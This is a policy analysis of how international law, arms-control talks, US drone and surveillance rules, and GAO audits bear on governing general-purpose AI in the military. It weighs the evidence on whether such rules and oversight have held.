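Governments have written treaties on cybercrime but none on cyber warfare. They have instead interpreted existing law to cover cyber operations, the approach that the United States and Russia now prefer for military AI. In 2013, a UN group of experts from 15 states agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. A larger group added eleven voluntary norms in 2015, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. The next group ended in 2017 without agreeing on a report, partly because of disagreement over the law of armed conflict. In 2021, a further group acknowledged that this law applies to cyber operations during armed conflicts.

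This approach produced principles much faster than a treaty would have. It also ruled out the argument that no law applies to computer networks. Dozens of governments have since published their own legal positions, which show where they disagree. The United Kingdom said in 2018 that entering another state's networks without permission does not by itself break a rule of sovereignty. France, a fellow NATO member, took nearly the opposite view a year later, and no court has settled the question.

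Evidence of restraint is much harder to find. On the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine, and the operator of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote contact with them. Western governments publicly blamed Russia, but no international court has held any state responsible for the attack. Interpretation might still have prevented worse operations. A state that calls off an attack on legal advice rarely announces it, so the public record is biased towards failure.

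The UN cybersecurity talks now focus on carrying out what states already accept. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that delegates prioritized existing confidence-building measures over new ones and dropped or deferred proposals without broad support. A permanent forum is useful, but it does not make voluntary norms binding. More than a decade of cyber experience supports the claim that old law can apply to new software, but offers little evidence that applying it is enough.

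### The conditions for lasting restraint

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed a wide range of past cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) and found that states are more likely to want limits on a weapon when it seems horrible and has little military value. Limits are more likely to work if they are clear, if states can verify compliance, and if only a few states need to take part. Morrow found that reciprocity and central control over the people who could break the rule also help.

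General-purpose AI plainly fails the test of low military value. It also does poorly on the test of horror, because a chatbot that summarises reports does not frighten people as gas does. It does somewhat better on the number of actors involved, since only a few companies build the leading models, but anyone can download and run the models that some developers release openly.

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies could agree on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised many questions about how much and where. Most proposals for AI resemble "some gas", because they permit a use with adequate testing or enough human judgement. A few rules are simpler, such as the one Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is clear and obviously in both countries' interest,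 but neither can inspect the other's command system.

The biggest problem is that compliance is hard to verify, which also weakens reciprocity. A British captain in 1939 could tell that a submarine had attacked without warning, but an army under fire cannot tell whether the enemy's officers spent an hour or ten seconds checking a model's suggestions. It therefore cannot reward care or respond in kind to carelessness, and it may assume the enemy was careless.

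The prospects for central control are more mixed. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, has more than a million users, and each can enter prompts that no lawyer has seen. That makes central control of AI more like controlling the treatment of prisoners than the storage of gas. But the military runs the networks these users work on, so it can record their prompts, block some connections and withdraw access. A state that wanted to keep its promises on AI could control its own staff more easily than it could reassure its rivals that it was complying.

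### How far the comparison can go

States choose which treaties to join, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. Suppose that 60 of 100 states have no interest in a weapon and all of them ratify a ban. Of the 40 that want the weapon, 10 ratify for appearances and use it anyway. Then 60 of the 70 ratifiers (86%) comply with the ban, and none of the other 30 states do. The treaty seems to make a large difference even though it hasn't changed any state's behaviour.

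Morrow's result for democracies may partly reflect this, since he treats ratification as a signal of what a democracy intends to do. The finding on joint ratification is harder to explain this way because it concerns how closely two enemies respond to each other, though it still comes from observing wars rather than from an experiment.

It is similarly hard to tell how much the law mattered in individual cases. Germany might have refrained from using gas because of the law, but it also feared retaliation, and its army depended on horses, which are difficult to protect from gas. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, but nobody can say how many there would be without the treaty, because alliances, sanctions and cost also discouraged states from building the bomb. It is also possible to underestimate a law's effect. The submarine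 rule looks like a complete failure, but a few captains let crews reach their lifeboats in the first months of the war.

Historians tend to study famous weapons, so the cases include few quiet successes. They also include no earlier software that could both draft letters and suggest targets. Morrow's data stop in 1991 and exclude civil wars. The cases are therefore more useful for identifying what usually goes wrong than for estimating the odds that an AI treaty would work. Treaties have usually fared badly when a weapon had high military value and violations could be hidden.

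### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Governments have mostly responded to military AI with non-binding declarations. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. Nearly 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the first summit's call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

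The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They pledge to conduct legal reviews, train staff to avoid automation bias and have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. An early version also called for human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, but the version opened for endorsement in November 2023 omitted this.

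The declaration's scope suits general-purpose AI unusually well. It covers decision-support systems and even finance and recruitment software, so it applies to a language model whatever the military uses the model for. But like the Pentagon's own principles, it calls for explicit, well-defined uses, which suits these models less well. It also requires no reports or inspections, and a government can stop following it without notice.

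### The talks in Geneva and what they cover

The only international talks that could realistically produce binding rules are about autonomous weapons. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which states can add protocols on particular weapons, as they did for blinding lasers. Governments held expert meetings there from 2014 and set up a formal group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's mandate from 2024 was to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

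Delegates attached very different meanings to that consensus. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, records Russia's view that existing law fully applies and that there is no convincing case for further restrictions. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute, and wanted to begin negotiating a protocol. A text can attract consensus because some of those who accept it expect it to change nothing. Turkey, for example, had already put on record that the text created no new obligations, even where it used the word "must", according to a United Nations transcript of the group's closing session.

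Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 states voted in a UN committee on 29 October to support negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained. But the convention works by consensus, so even one state can block an agreement. Its members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

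The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that the Swiss chair called the deal a concrete result in a divided world. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate requires the group to write an instrument, where the old one covered only its elements, but the states that opposed a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

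Some observers quoted by Farge want supporters to prepare talks outside the convention. Canada and other countries did this for mines after the convention's consensus rule produced only weak restrictions in 1996, and they negotiated the 1997 ban in little more than a year. The treaty was strong, but the largest military powers did not join. Their absence would matter more for AI, because the companies that build the leading models are based in those countries.

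The group's mandate probably covers only a small part of the military's general-purpose AI. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" arrangement of at least one weapon and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. A language model alone falls outside this description because it contains no weapon. A model that flags buildings in Maven also falls outside it, as long as an officer chooses which ones to attack.

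A model that guides an armed drone could fall within the Geneva group's definition, which is stricter than American policy on this point. Before the group adopted its report, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. If a drone could hunt for fuel trucks in a valley but its manual forbade ordering it to do so, it might avoid senior review under Directive 3000.09. Under the chair's reading, it would still count as autonomous because it can pick the trucks itself.

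That reading could extend further than some delegations intended. A headquarters might connect a target-ranking model to a group of armed drones and add a button for an officer to approve each strike. If staff can turn off the approval step in the settings, the whole system is arguably capable of attacking without a person. The phrase "functionally integrated" might then cover the model even if it runs on a distant server. States that use such networks would probably resist this interpretation, and the chair's explanation does not bind them.

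The requirements could be demanding for models that fall within the definition. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) notes that the July draft of the report required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A developer would struggle to show that a large language model meets these requirements. But the July draft did not include the ICRC's proposals to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict all others to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The second proposal would rule out targeting a civilian bus that had carried soldiers an hour earlier, the kind of target a model could easily suggest from old data.

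The December draft also calls on states to prevent and reduce automation bias, but only for weapons that can select and engage targets on their own. An officer who approves buildings from a list in Maven risks that bias with every decision, but the talks as now defined would leave that software to national rules.

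## How national policy and oversight fared with drones and mass surveillance

Since the Geneva talks leave most military AI to national rules, it matters how well such rules have worked before. The United States governed armed drones and the bulk collection of telephone records mainly through internal rules, which officials wrote, interpreted and enforced themselves. The drone programme provides better evidence of how well these rules worked, because journalists and researchers counted deaths while presidents changed the rules four times in twelve years.

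### The near-certainty standard

From 2002, the United States used drones to kill suspected terrorists in countries where it was not openly at war, mainly Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. President Obama announced stricter rules for these strikes in May 2013. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The target also had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible.

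The requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians was much stricter than the law of armed conflict, which allows a strike that a commander expects to kill some civilians if the number is not excessive. It was also more specific, since a planner who expected to kill one bystander knew that the strike could not go ahead. But it did not define near certainty as a percentage. If officials took it to mean 95%, up to five strikes in every hundred could harm civilians.

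Before an agency could put a named person on the target list, its lawyers had to confirm that the person was a lawful target. Officials from several departments then reviewed the intelligence. The head of the agency could approve the target only if the other department heads agreed. Otherwise, the president decided. After a strike, the agency had 48 hours to report how many fighters it had killed or wounded and what other damage it had done.

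The rules applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", and the president could approve exceptions. They also created no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

### Whether the rules reduced civilian deaths

Bennett-Jones (2015) compared strikes before and after Obama's speech, using the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's counts. The last column divides deaths by strikes.

| Country and period | Strikes | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per strike |
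|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, before the speech | 371 | 416–953 | 1.1–2.6 |
| Pakistan, after | 42 | 0–6 | 0–0.1 |
| Yemen, before | at least 54 | 49–56 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Yemen, after | 23 | 7–24 | 0.3–1.0 |

Civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan fell sharply, but the fall began before the speech. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, date it to July 2011, when, according to officials they interviewed, the government was already phasing in the standard. In their data, 263 strikes before that date killed about 607 civilians, and 167 strikes after it killed about 90. At the earlier rate, the later strikes would have killed about 385. Raman and colleagues compared the trends before and after July 2011 and estimated that the policy prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month.

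That estimate is less certain than it looks. The researchers chose July 2011 partly because a statistical test found a break in the data then, which makes it easier to find a sudden drop at that date. When they used a four-year window on each side and their most cautious method, the estimate fell to 8.5 deaths a month and was no longer statistically significant. They also lacked the data to compare Pakistan with a country where the rules had not changed.

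Bennett-Jones offers other explanations for the drop in deaths, including better intelligence, missiles with smaller explosions and drones that could stay in the air longer. Such improvements usually arrive gradually, so they explain a sudden drop less well than a new rule does. But the same rule had no clear effect in Yemen, where American intelligence was poorer and the military had more control of the strikes than the CIA did. The rule probably saved many lives in Pakistan, but only because the people applying it could find out who was in a building.

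Even there, a judgment of near certainty could be wrong. In January 2015 a CIA strike near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The agency had watched the site for hundreds of hours without learning that they were inside. Obama disclosed their deaths in April, two months after Bennett-Jones reported no confirmed civilian deaths in Pakistan since the speech.

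### Why official and independent counts differ

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published the first official total in 2016. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes* (2016) estimated that 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 killed between 64 and 116 non-combatants. The Bureau's range was 380 to 801, according to one of its articles, republished by Transcend Media Service (2016).

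Much of the gap between official and outside counts of civilian deaths comes from differences over who was a combatant. ODNI argued that the government had intercepted messages, video and informants that outsiders lacked, and that some local reports repeated terrorist propaganda. Both points are reasonable, but ODNI published totals without a list of strikes, so outsiders could not check individual cases. An official who had helped write the policy told Raman and colleagues that the American figures were too low. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, also found that open sources indicated more civilian deaths than official statements did.

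For 2016, the official and independent figures were much closer. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) reported one non-combatant death in 53 strikes and no discrepancies with "credible reporting" from outside groups. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama's Covert Drone War in Numbers* (2017) put civilian deaths in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia at four to six. ODNI may not have considered all the reports behind the Bureau's figure credible.

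Obama tried to make such reports routine. The White House's *Executive Order 13732* (2016) required agencies to investigate civilian deaths and offer condolences, and required ODNI to publish figures by 1 May each year. The Trump administration missed the 2018 deadline, then revoked the reporting requirement through the White House's *Executive Order 13862* (2019) but kept the rest of the order. Trump told Congress that a report the Pentagon already had to produce under a 2017 statute was "more comprehensive in certain ways". That report did cover more countries, including Afghanistan and Iraq, but it covered only military operations, so the public lost its one regular figure that included CIA strikes.

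The Pentagon still publishes figures for civilians killed in its operations. Its total for 2025 was 153, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), but that left out everyone killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The monitoring group Airwars had counted at least 224 civilian deaths from that year's American strikes in Yemen alone.

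### Four sets of rules in twelve years

| Rules | Who approved strikes | Certainty that the target was present | Certainty that no civilians would be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Senior officials, sometimes the president | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 2017 | Often commanders, under an approved plan | Lower, according to press reports | Near certainty, with variations |
| 2022 | The president, for each named target | Near certainty | Near certainty, with variations |
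| 2025 | The 2017 rules again | As in 2017 | As in 2017 |

The White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) let agencies seek approval for a "persistent campaign" rather than for each target. Human Rights Watch (2017) warned that American forces could now strike without senior officials vetting each attack.

The main document still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. According to Gulf News, the Biden administration later found that the operating rules for some countries kept this standard for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" for civilian men. People outside government could not have learned this from the main document, which was itself secret. The government refused to confirm that the rules existed until a court rejected its position, according to the ACLU (2020), the civil liberties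 group that brought the case with the *New York Times*.

Officials could also avoid the rules by reclassifying a place. In 2016 the Obama administration declared the Libyan city of Surt an area of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from the 2013 limits. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* noted that about 420 airstrikes followed. Most of them cannot have been in ODNI's count for 2016, since its total was 53. The Trump administration reclassified parts of Yemen and Somalia in early 2017. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in those two countries during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total. The administration's new rules cannot explain the whole increase, because it adopted them only late that year.

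The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which President Biden approved in October 2022, restored the near-certainty standard for both the target and civilians. It did not cover strikes in defence of foreign partners under attack, and the ACLU objected that the administration had used this exception repeatedly in Somalia. Casualty figures are of little use for judging the effect of the 2022 rules, because the United States was carrying out few strikes by then. Airwars found that the United States declared fewer strikes in 2022 than in any year since 2001.

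President Trump rescinded Biden's rules ten days into his second term and reinstated the 2017 rules, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Weeks later, Hegseth signed a directive that relaxed limits on strikes and raids and widened the range of people forces could target (CBS News, *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*). According to Air Force Times (2025), the main argument for the change is that commanders can respond faster when a target may soon move. The 2013 guidance had a procedure for fleeting opportunities, but it required the president to decide, which could easily take longer than the opportunity lasted.

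The government also widened its view of what was lawful by applying existing legal terms to more people. In an Obama-era paper, the Justice Department argued that a threat could be "imminent" without clear evidence of a specific attack in the near future. Since September 2025 the Trump administration has used similar language about self-defence to justify killing people it suspects of smuggling drugs by boat, although many outside lawyers regard those killings as unlawful.

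### What the courts did

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen and al-Qaeda preacher in Yemen. Judge John Bates found it odd that the government needed a court's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but not to kill one. He still dismissed the case, because the father had no standing to sue for an adult son and because the Constitution left such decisions to the elected branches.

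A drone strike killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011, and another killed his 16-year-old son Abdulrahman two weeks later. The family sued again, this time for damages. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected the government's claim that courts had no role, but ruled that the family could not seek damages from officials unless Congress had passed a law allowing it. The family did not appeal. When an appeals court dismissed a Yemeni family's case in 2017, Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but called congressional oversight of drones "a joke".

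Israel's Supreme Court took the opposite approach in December 2006, when it ruled on two human rights groups' challenge to targeted killings. It neither banned nor approved the practice as a whole, but set conditions for it. The army needs reliable information about the target's identity and activities, may not kill someone it could reasonably arrest, and must keep civilian harm proportionate. An independent investigation must follow each attack. These conditions resemble parts of Obama's guidance, but an Israeli prime minister cannot revoke them by memorandum.

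Enforcement fell short of the judgment. In 2008 the newspaper *Haaretz* reported, based on leaked military documents, that commanders had approved killing suspects whom troops might have been able to arrest. The attorney general found no breach of the judgment, and the soldier who leaked the documents went to prison. The judgment gave critics a binding standard to cite, but they still needed a leak to find out whether the army was following it.

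### How "relevant" came to mean everything

In 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, began collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk on the president's authority alone. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act.

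Section 215 let the FBI obtain records if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The government argued that all call records were relevant, because analysts might need the whole collection to find a terrorist's unknown contacts. By that reasoning, almost any large set of data about Americans is relevant to some investigation. The court accepted the argument in 2006 without a written opinion, and published its first full explanation only in 2013, after the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2011 although many House members had never seen the government's description of the programme.

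The NSA's internal limits also required an analyst to have reasonable suspicion that a number had links to terrorism before searching the records for it. In 2009 the NSA admitted that an automated system had been checking new records against 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed that test. Judge Reggie Walton concluded that the programme's privacy safeguards had "never functioned effectively", and for several months the agency had to ask the court before most searches. The NSA's own review found that no single person had understood how the whole system worked. Maven could have the same problem, because it has absorbed several older systems and its commercial models change often.

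The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published its report on the collection in January 2014. In a lawful search, analysts could follow calls from a suspect's number to its contacts, then to their contacts, then one step further. In the report's example, each number has 75 new contacts, so one search would cover 75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 numbers. About 300 such searches a year could cover some 128 million numbers, less any overlap.

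The board found, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and the law let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. The two dissenters thought the government's reading reasonable, and more than a dozen judges had accepted it. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States.

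A federal appeals court also rejected the government's reading of Section 215 in May 2015. In June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection under that section. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order based on a specific term, such as a telephone number, to obtain them. The law limited searches to two steps, which in the board's example would cover 5,700 numbers, compared with 427,575 for three steps. It also required the government to publish the secret court's significant opinions, though it could redact or summarize them.

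In 2017 the NSA received 534 million call records under orders covering 40 targets, although that figure includes duplicates. In 2018 it deleted three years of records because phone companies had sent some that it had no authority to receive. It then stopped collecting records this way, and Congress let the legal authority to do so lapse in 2020.

Congress acted only after a leak, nine years after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved the bulk collection of phone records. In January 2025, President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. Contract disputes now include whether the military may use commercial AI to analyse data about Americans.

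### The civilian harm plan and its reduction

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. Nobody lost their job over the strike, but after newspaper investigations into it and others, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. The plan was the Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to prevent civilian deaths.

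The plan placed specialists in military headquarters and created a centre to study civilian harm and train staff. It also called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of the risks before an attack (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). These specialists could have told a commander that a building on a model's target list was now a shelter. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 made the plan's main duties standing policy, and Congress had already written the centre into law.

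Hegseth dismantled most of the civilian-protection programme in 2025, months before the war with Iran. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised him to keep it. *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit from nearly 200 staff* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that about two dozen staff remain, but the outlet is small and the exact figures are uncertain. According to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), the department also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The staff cuts left fewer people to catch any mistakes the assistant made.

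*Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026) reports that members of Congress warned that the cuts might be illegal. Rose and Allam thought that criticism of later civilian deaths might lead to the cuts being partly reversed. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation when a civilian-protection group it had helped to found met at NATO headquarters, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

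### Whether internal rules hold under pressure

The fall in civilian deaths in Pakistan is good evidence that an internal rule can change behaviour. The rule bound analysts, lawyers and commanders who had not chosen it, and it changed the questions they had to answer before a strike. It could therefore have reduced deaths even if Obama would have been careful without it. Obama gave some of the credit to human rights groups, whose criticism he thought kept officials "on their toes". If so, the rule worked partly because outsiders could count the dead, which makes the secrecy around targeting software a more serious problem.

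The rules were easiest to set aside when fighting intensified. When the United States began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014, the White House confirmed that the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed did not apply there. Raman and colleagues describe similar pressure in Afghanistan, where General Stanley McChrystal proposed a medal for "courageous restraint". His effort saved civilians, but more American soldiers died and the military soon abandoned it. Critics of such a rule can name soldiers who may have died because of it, while its defenders can usually only estimate how many civilians it saved.

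Putting a rule in a statute helped in some cases. The Pentagon's casualty report, which a statute requires, outlasted the reporting requirement in Obama's order, and a statute forced the NSA to end its bulk collection. But the law that created the civilian protection centre did not stop Hegseth from cutting its staff. Congress can check fairly easily whether the department has obeyed a ban or met a reporting deadline, but it is much harder to make an unwilling secretary run an office well. A law requiring tests of military AI could fail in the same way if the Pentagon kept the requirement but cut the number of testers.

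## What audits show about compliance with the Pentagon's own AI rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined whether the Pentagon follows its own AI rules and has the staff to apply them. It published its main report on this, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 14 October 2026. A Senate report on the fiscal year 2025 defense bill had called for a review of how the department implements and oversees Responsible AI, including the six tenets that a deputy secretary set out in a 2021 memo.

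The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO read documents, interviewed officials and surveyed 10 parts of the department, asking each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on a small news site, lists the 10 parts: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two commands (Special Operations and Cyber), and three agencies that work on intelligence, mapping and threats from weapons of mass destruction.

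### What the 10 officials reported

NPR reported that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. A team that takes the tenets seriously should be looking for risks, so it is more worrying that the other four officials' teams had identified none, unless their projects had barely begun.

Four officials also said that the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that no requirement in those four cases matched the tenets. In military purchasing, requirements are the written list of what a system must do. Contractors build to that list and testers test against it. If the list doesn't mention a record of the model's outputs, for example, the contractor has no obligation to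 build one.

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven expected monitoring. The three may have worked on development while another office planned the monitoring. But developers have to build the logs used for monitoring, so they need to know whether it is planned.

Most of the projects had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. Nine of the 10 organisations had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, but only seven had done the same for oversight activities.

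Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. She said that people who build AI at the Pentagon understood the tenets to be important, but that they were not rules. If she is right, the four projects whose requirements did not address the tenets had not broken any rule.

### How far 10 projects can stand for the rest

The department had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and officials in its AI office thought the real total was probably higher. GAO warned that its 10 cases could not show how widespread the problems were. Even a random sample of 10 would be too small to show this. If three of 10 randomly chosen officials didn't know about monitoring, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all projects with that problem would be about 7% to 65%, or roughly 25 to 247 of the 378.

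The sample was not random either. It included one project from each organisation, so the Defense Threat Reduction Agency counted for as much as the Army. Oversight of the other projects is probably worse if organisations tend to put forward projects they are proud of, but it may be better if the sample leaned towards riskier ones. The survey is good evidence that some AI projects, including weapons, had gaps in their oversight, but it is almost no use for estimating how many.

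GAO's audit is also weak evidence about general-purpose AI. GAO names "automatic target recognition and agentic AI" among the cases, so at least one project involved agents. An NPR photo caption describes three others as weapons projects for counter-camouflage and target recognition, which are usually purpose-built systems. The totals combine both kinds, so readers can't tell from them whether the agents had more or less oversight than the target-recognition systems.

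The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, before GenAI.mil opened and before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy redefined Responsible AI. GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026, but the officials' answers describe the earlier period, when far fewer people in the department had access to a commercial language model.

A general-purpose model also makes use cases harder to count. GAO defines a use case as a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. A target recogniser has one or two, but GenAI.mil has as many as its users can think of. Listing the platform once in the department's inventory would leave out nearly everything people do with it, while listing every agent would have added 100,000 entries in about two weeks of spring 2026.

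The public cannot check the Department of Defense's list of its AI uses. Most federal agencies must publish such an inventory, but the department is exempt, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). For that audit, GAO chose four defense purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. Auditors can therefore see some of what the department keeps secret, though they may not be able to publish it.

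GAO looked at staffing, procedures and officials' awareness of the guidance. No audit of this kind tests whether an attack was lawful. A project could do well in all three areas and still contribute to an unlawful attack, while a careful commander could lawfully use a badly documented tool.

### The office behind the guidance

The Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief Digital and AI Office, gives the rest of the department tools and advice for applying the tenets. A 2023 memo authorised 10 posts for the division, including an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled three of them by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others while the AI office was restructuring.

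Three people for 378 projects is 126 projects each. That ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because the services and agencies are supposed to apply the tenets themselves and appoint their own Responsible AI leads. But the officials surveyed said better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them, and the division is the obvious place to find such people.

In August 2025, before the restructuring, the department made the AI office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. In his January strategy, Hegseth told the same under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). The under secretary now oversees both the staff who promote Responsible AI and a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

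Coordination had lapsed before that move. The Responsible AI Working Council, a forum for officials from across the department, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force was building its own system for governing AI and had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices, according to Bot Mutiny. The council has resumed its meetings, but it had no charter to define its responsibilities or how often it must meet.

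By April 2026 the department had finished 35 of the 64 lines of effort in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, or about 55%. Its own targets were 76% for fiscal year 2025 and 84% for fiscal year 2026, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), an article from Bureaucracy Times, another small outlet. The article also reports GAO's finding that the AI office counted completed tasks but had no measure of Responsible AI itself. The department could therefore finish all 64 lines of effort and still not know whether its systems had become more reliable.

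Two of the survey responses raise problems that matter a great deal for general-purpose AI. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, where most targeting work happens. Engineers could fix that with enough time and money. The Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lack transparency about their data and algorithms, a problem that is harder to resolve.

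The department's manual on testing AI, which Courtney quotes, requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, since a model can score well on examples it has already seen. The maker of a small image recogniser can hand over its training pictures for comparison. For a language model trained on much of the internet, testers would need the supplier's help to look for overlaps, or would have to write new tests and keep them secret.

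GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication. Doing both would still not require any project to write the tenets into its requirements.

### What happened to earlier advice

The department has long accepted advice on AI and been slow to act on it. An earlier GAO audit, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), found that the first inventory of AI activities left out classified ones and that nobody had clearly defined each organisation's responsibilities. The department agreed to all seven recommendations and has carried out six, but the one on responsibilities was still open in August 2025.

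GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. In November 2024, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) found that the AI office was overdue in writing its AI policy and a plan for carrying out its AI strategy. The delay left the office's role unclear and caused confusion with the department's chief information officer.

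| GAO audit | Subject | Recommendations to the department | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | AI strategy, inventory and responsibilities | 7 | 6 implemented, 1 open |
| December 2023 | AI workforce | 3 | 2 open, 1 partly addressed |
| December 2025 | Weapons testing policy | 13 | All open in March 2026 |
| April 2026 | Lessons from buying AI | 1 | Accepted |
| October 2026 | Responsible AI | 2 | Both open |

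The table makes the department look slightly worse than it should, because several recommendations are recent and some have planned completion dates as late as 2028. But a recommendation can also be marked "implemented" before the underlying problem is fixed. In 2022 GAO asked for guidance that defined outcomes and included performance indicators for AI. It closed that recommendation after the department published a strategy and guidance describing how it would set and review such indicators, but four years after the original request, the AI office still had no measure of whether Responsible AI was working.

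The April 2026 audit found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, including which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. An officer negotiating with Google for a commercial model might therefore repeat a mistake that a colleague made with OpenAI. GAO cannot force the department to make changes, but in October it suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on collaboration and the workforce.

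### Fewer people to oversee weapons tests

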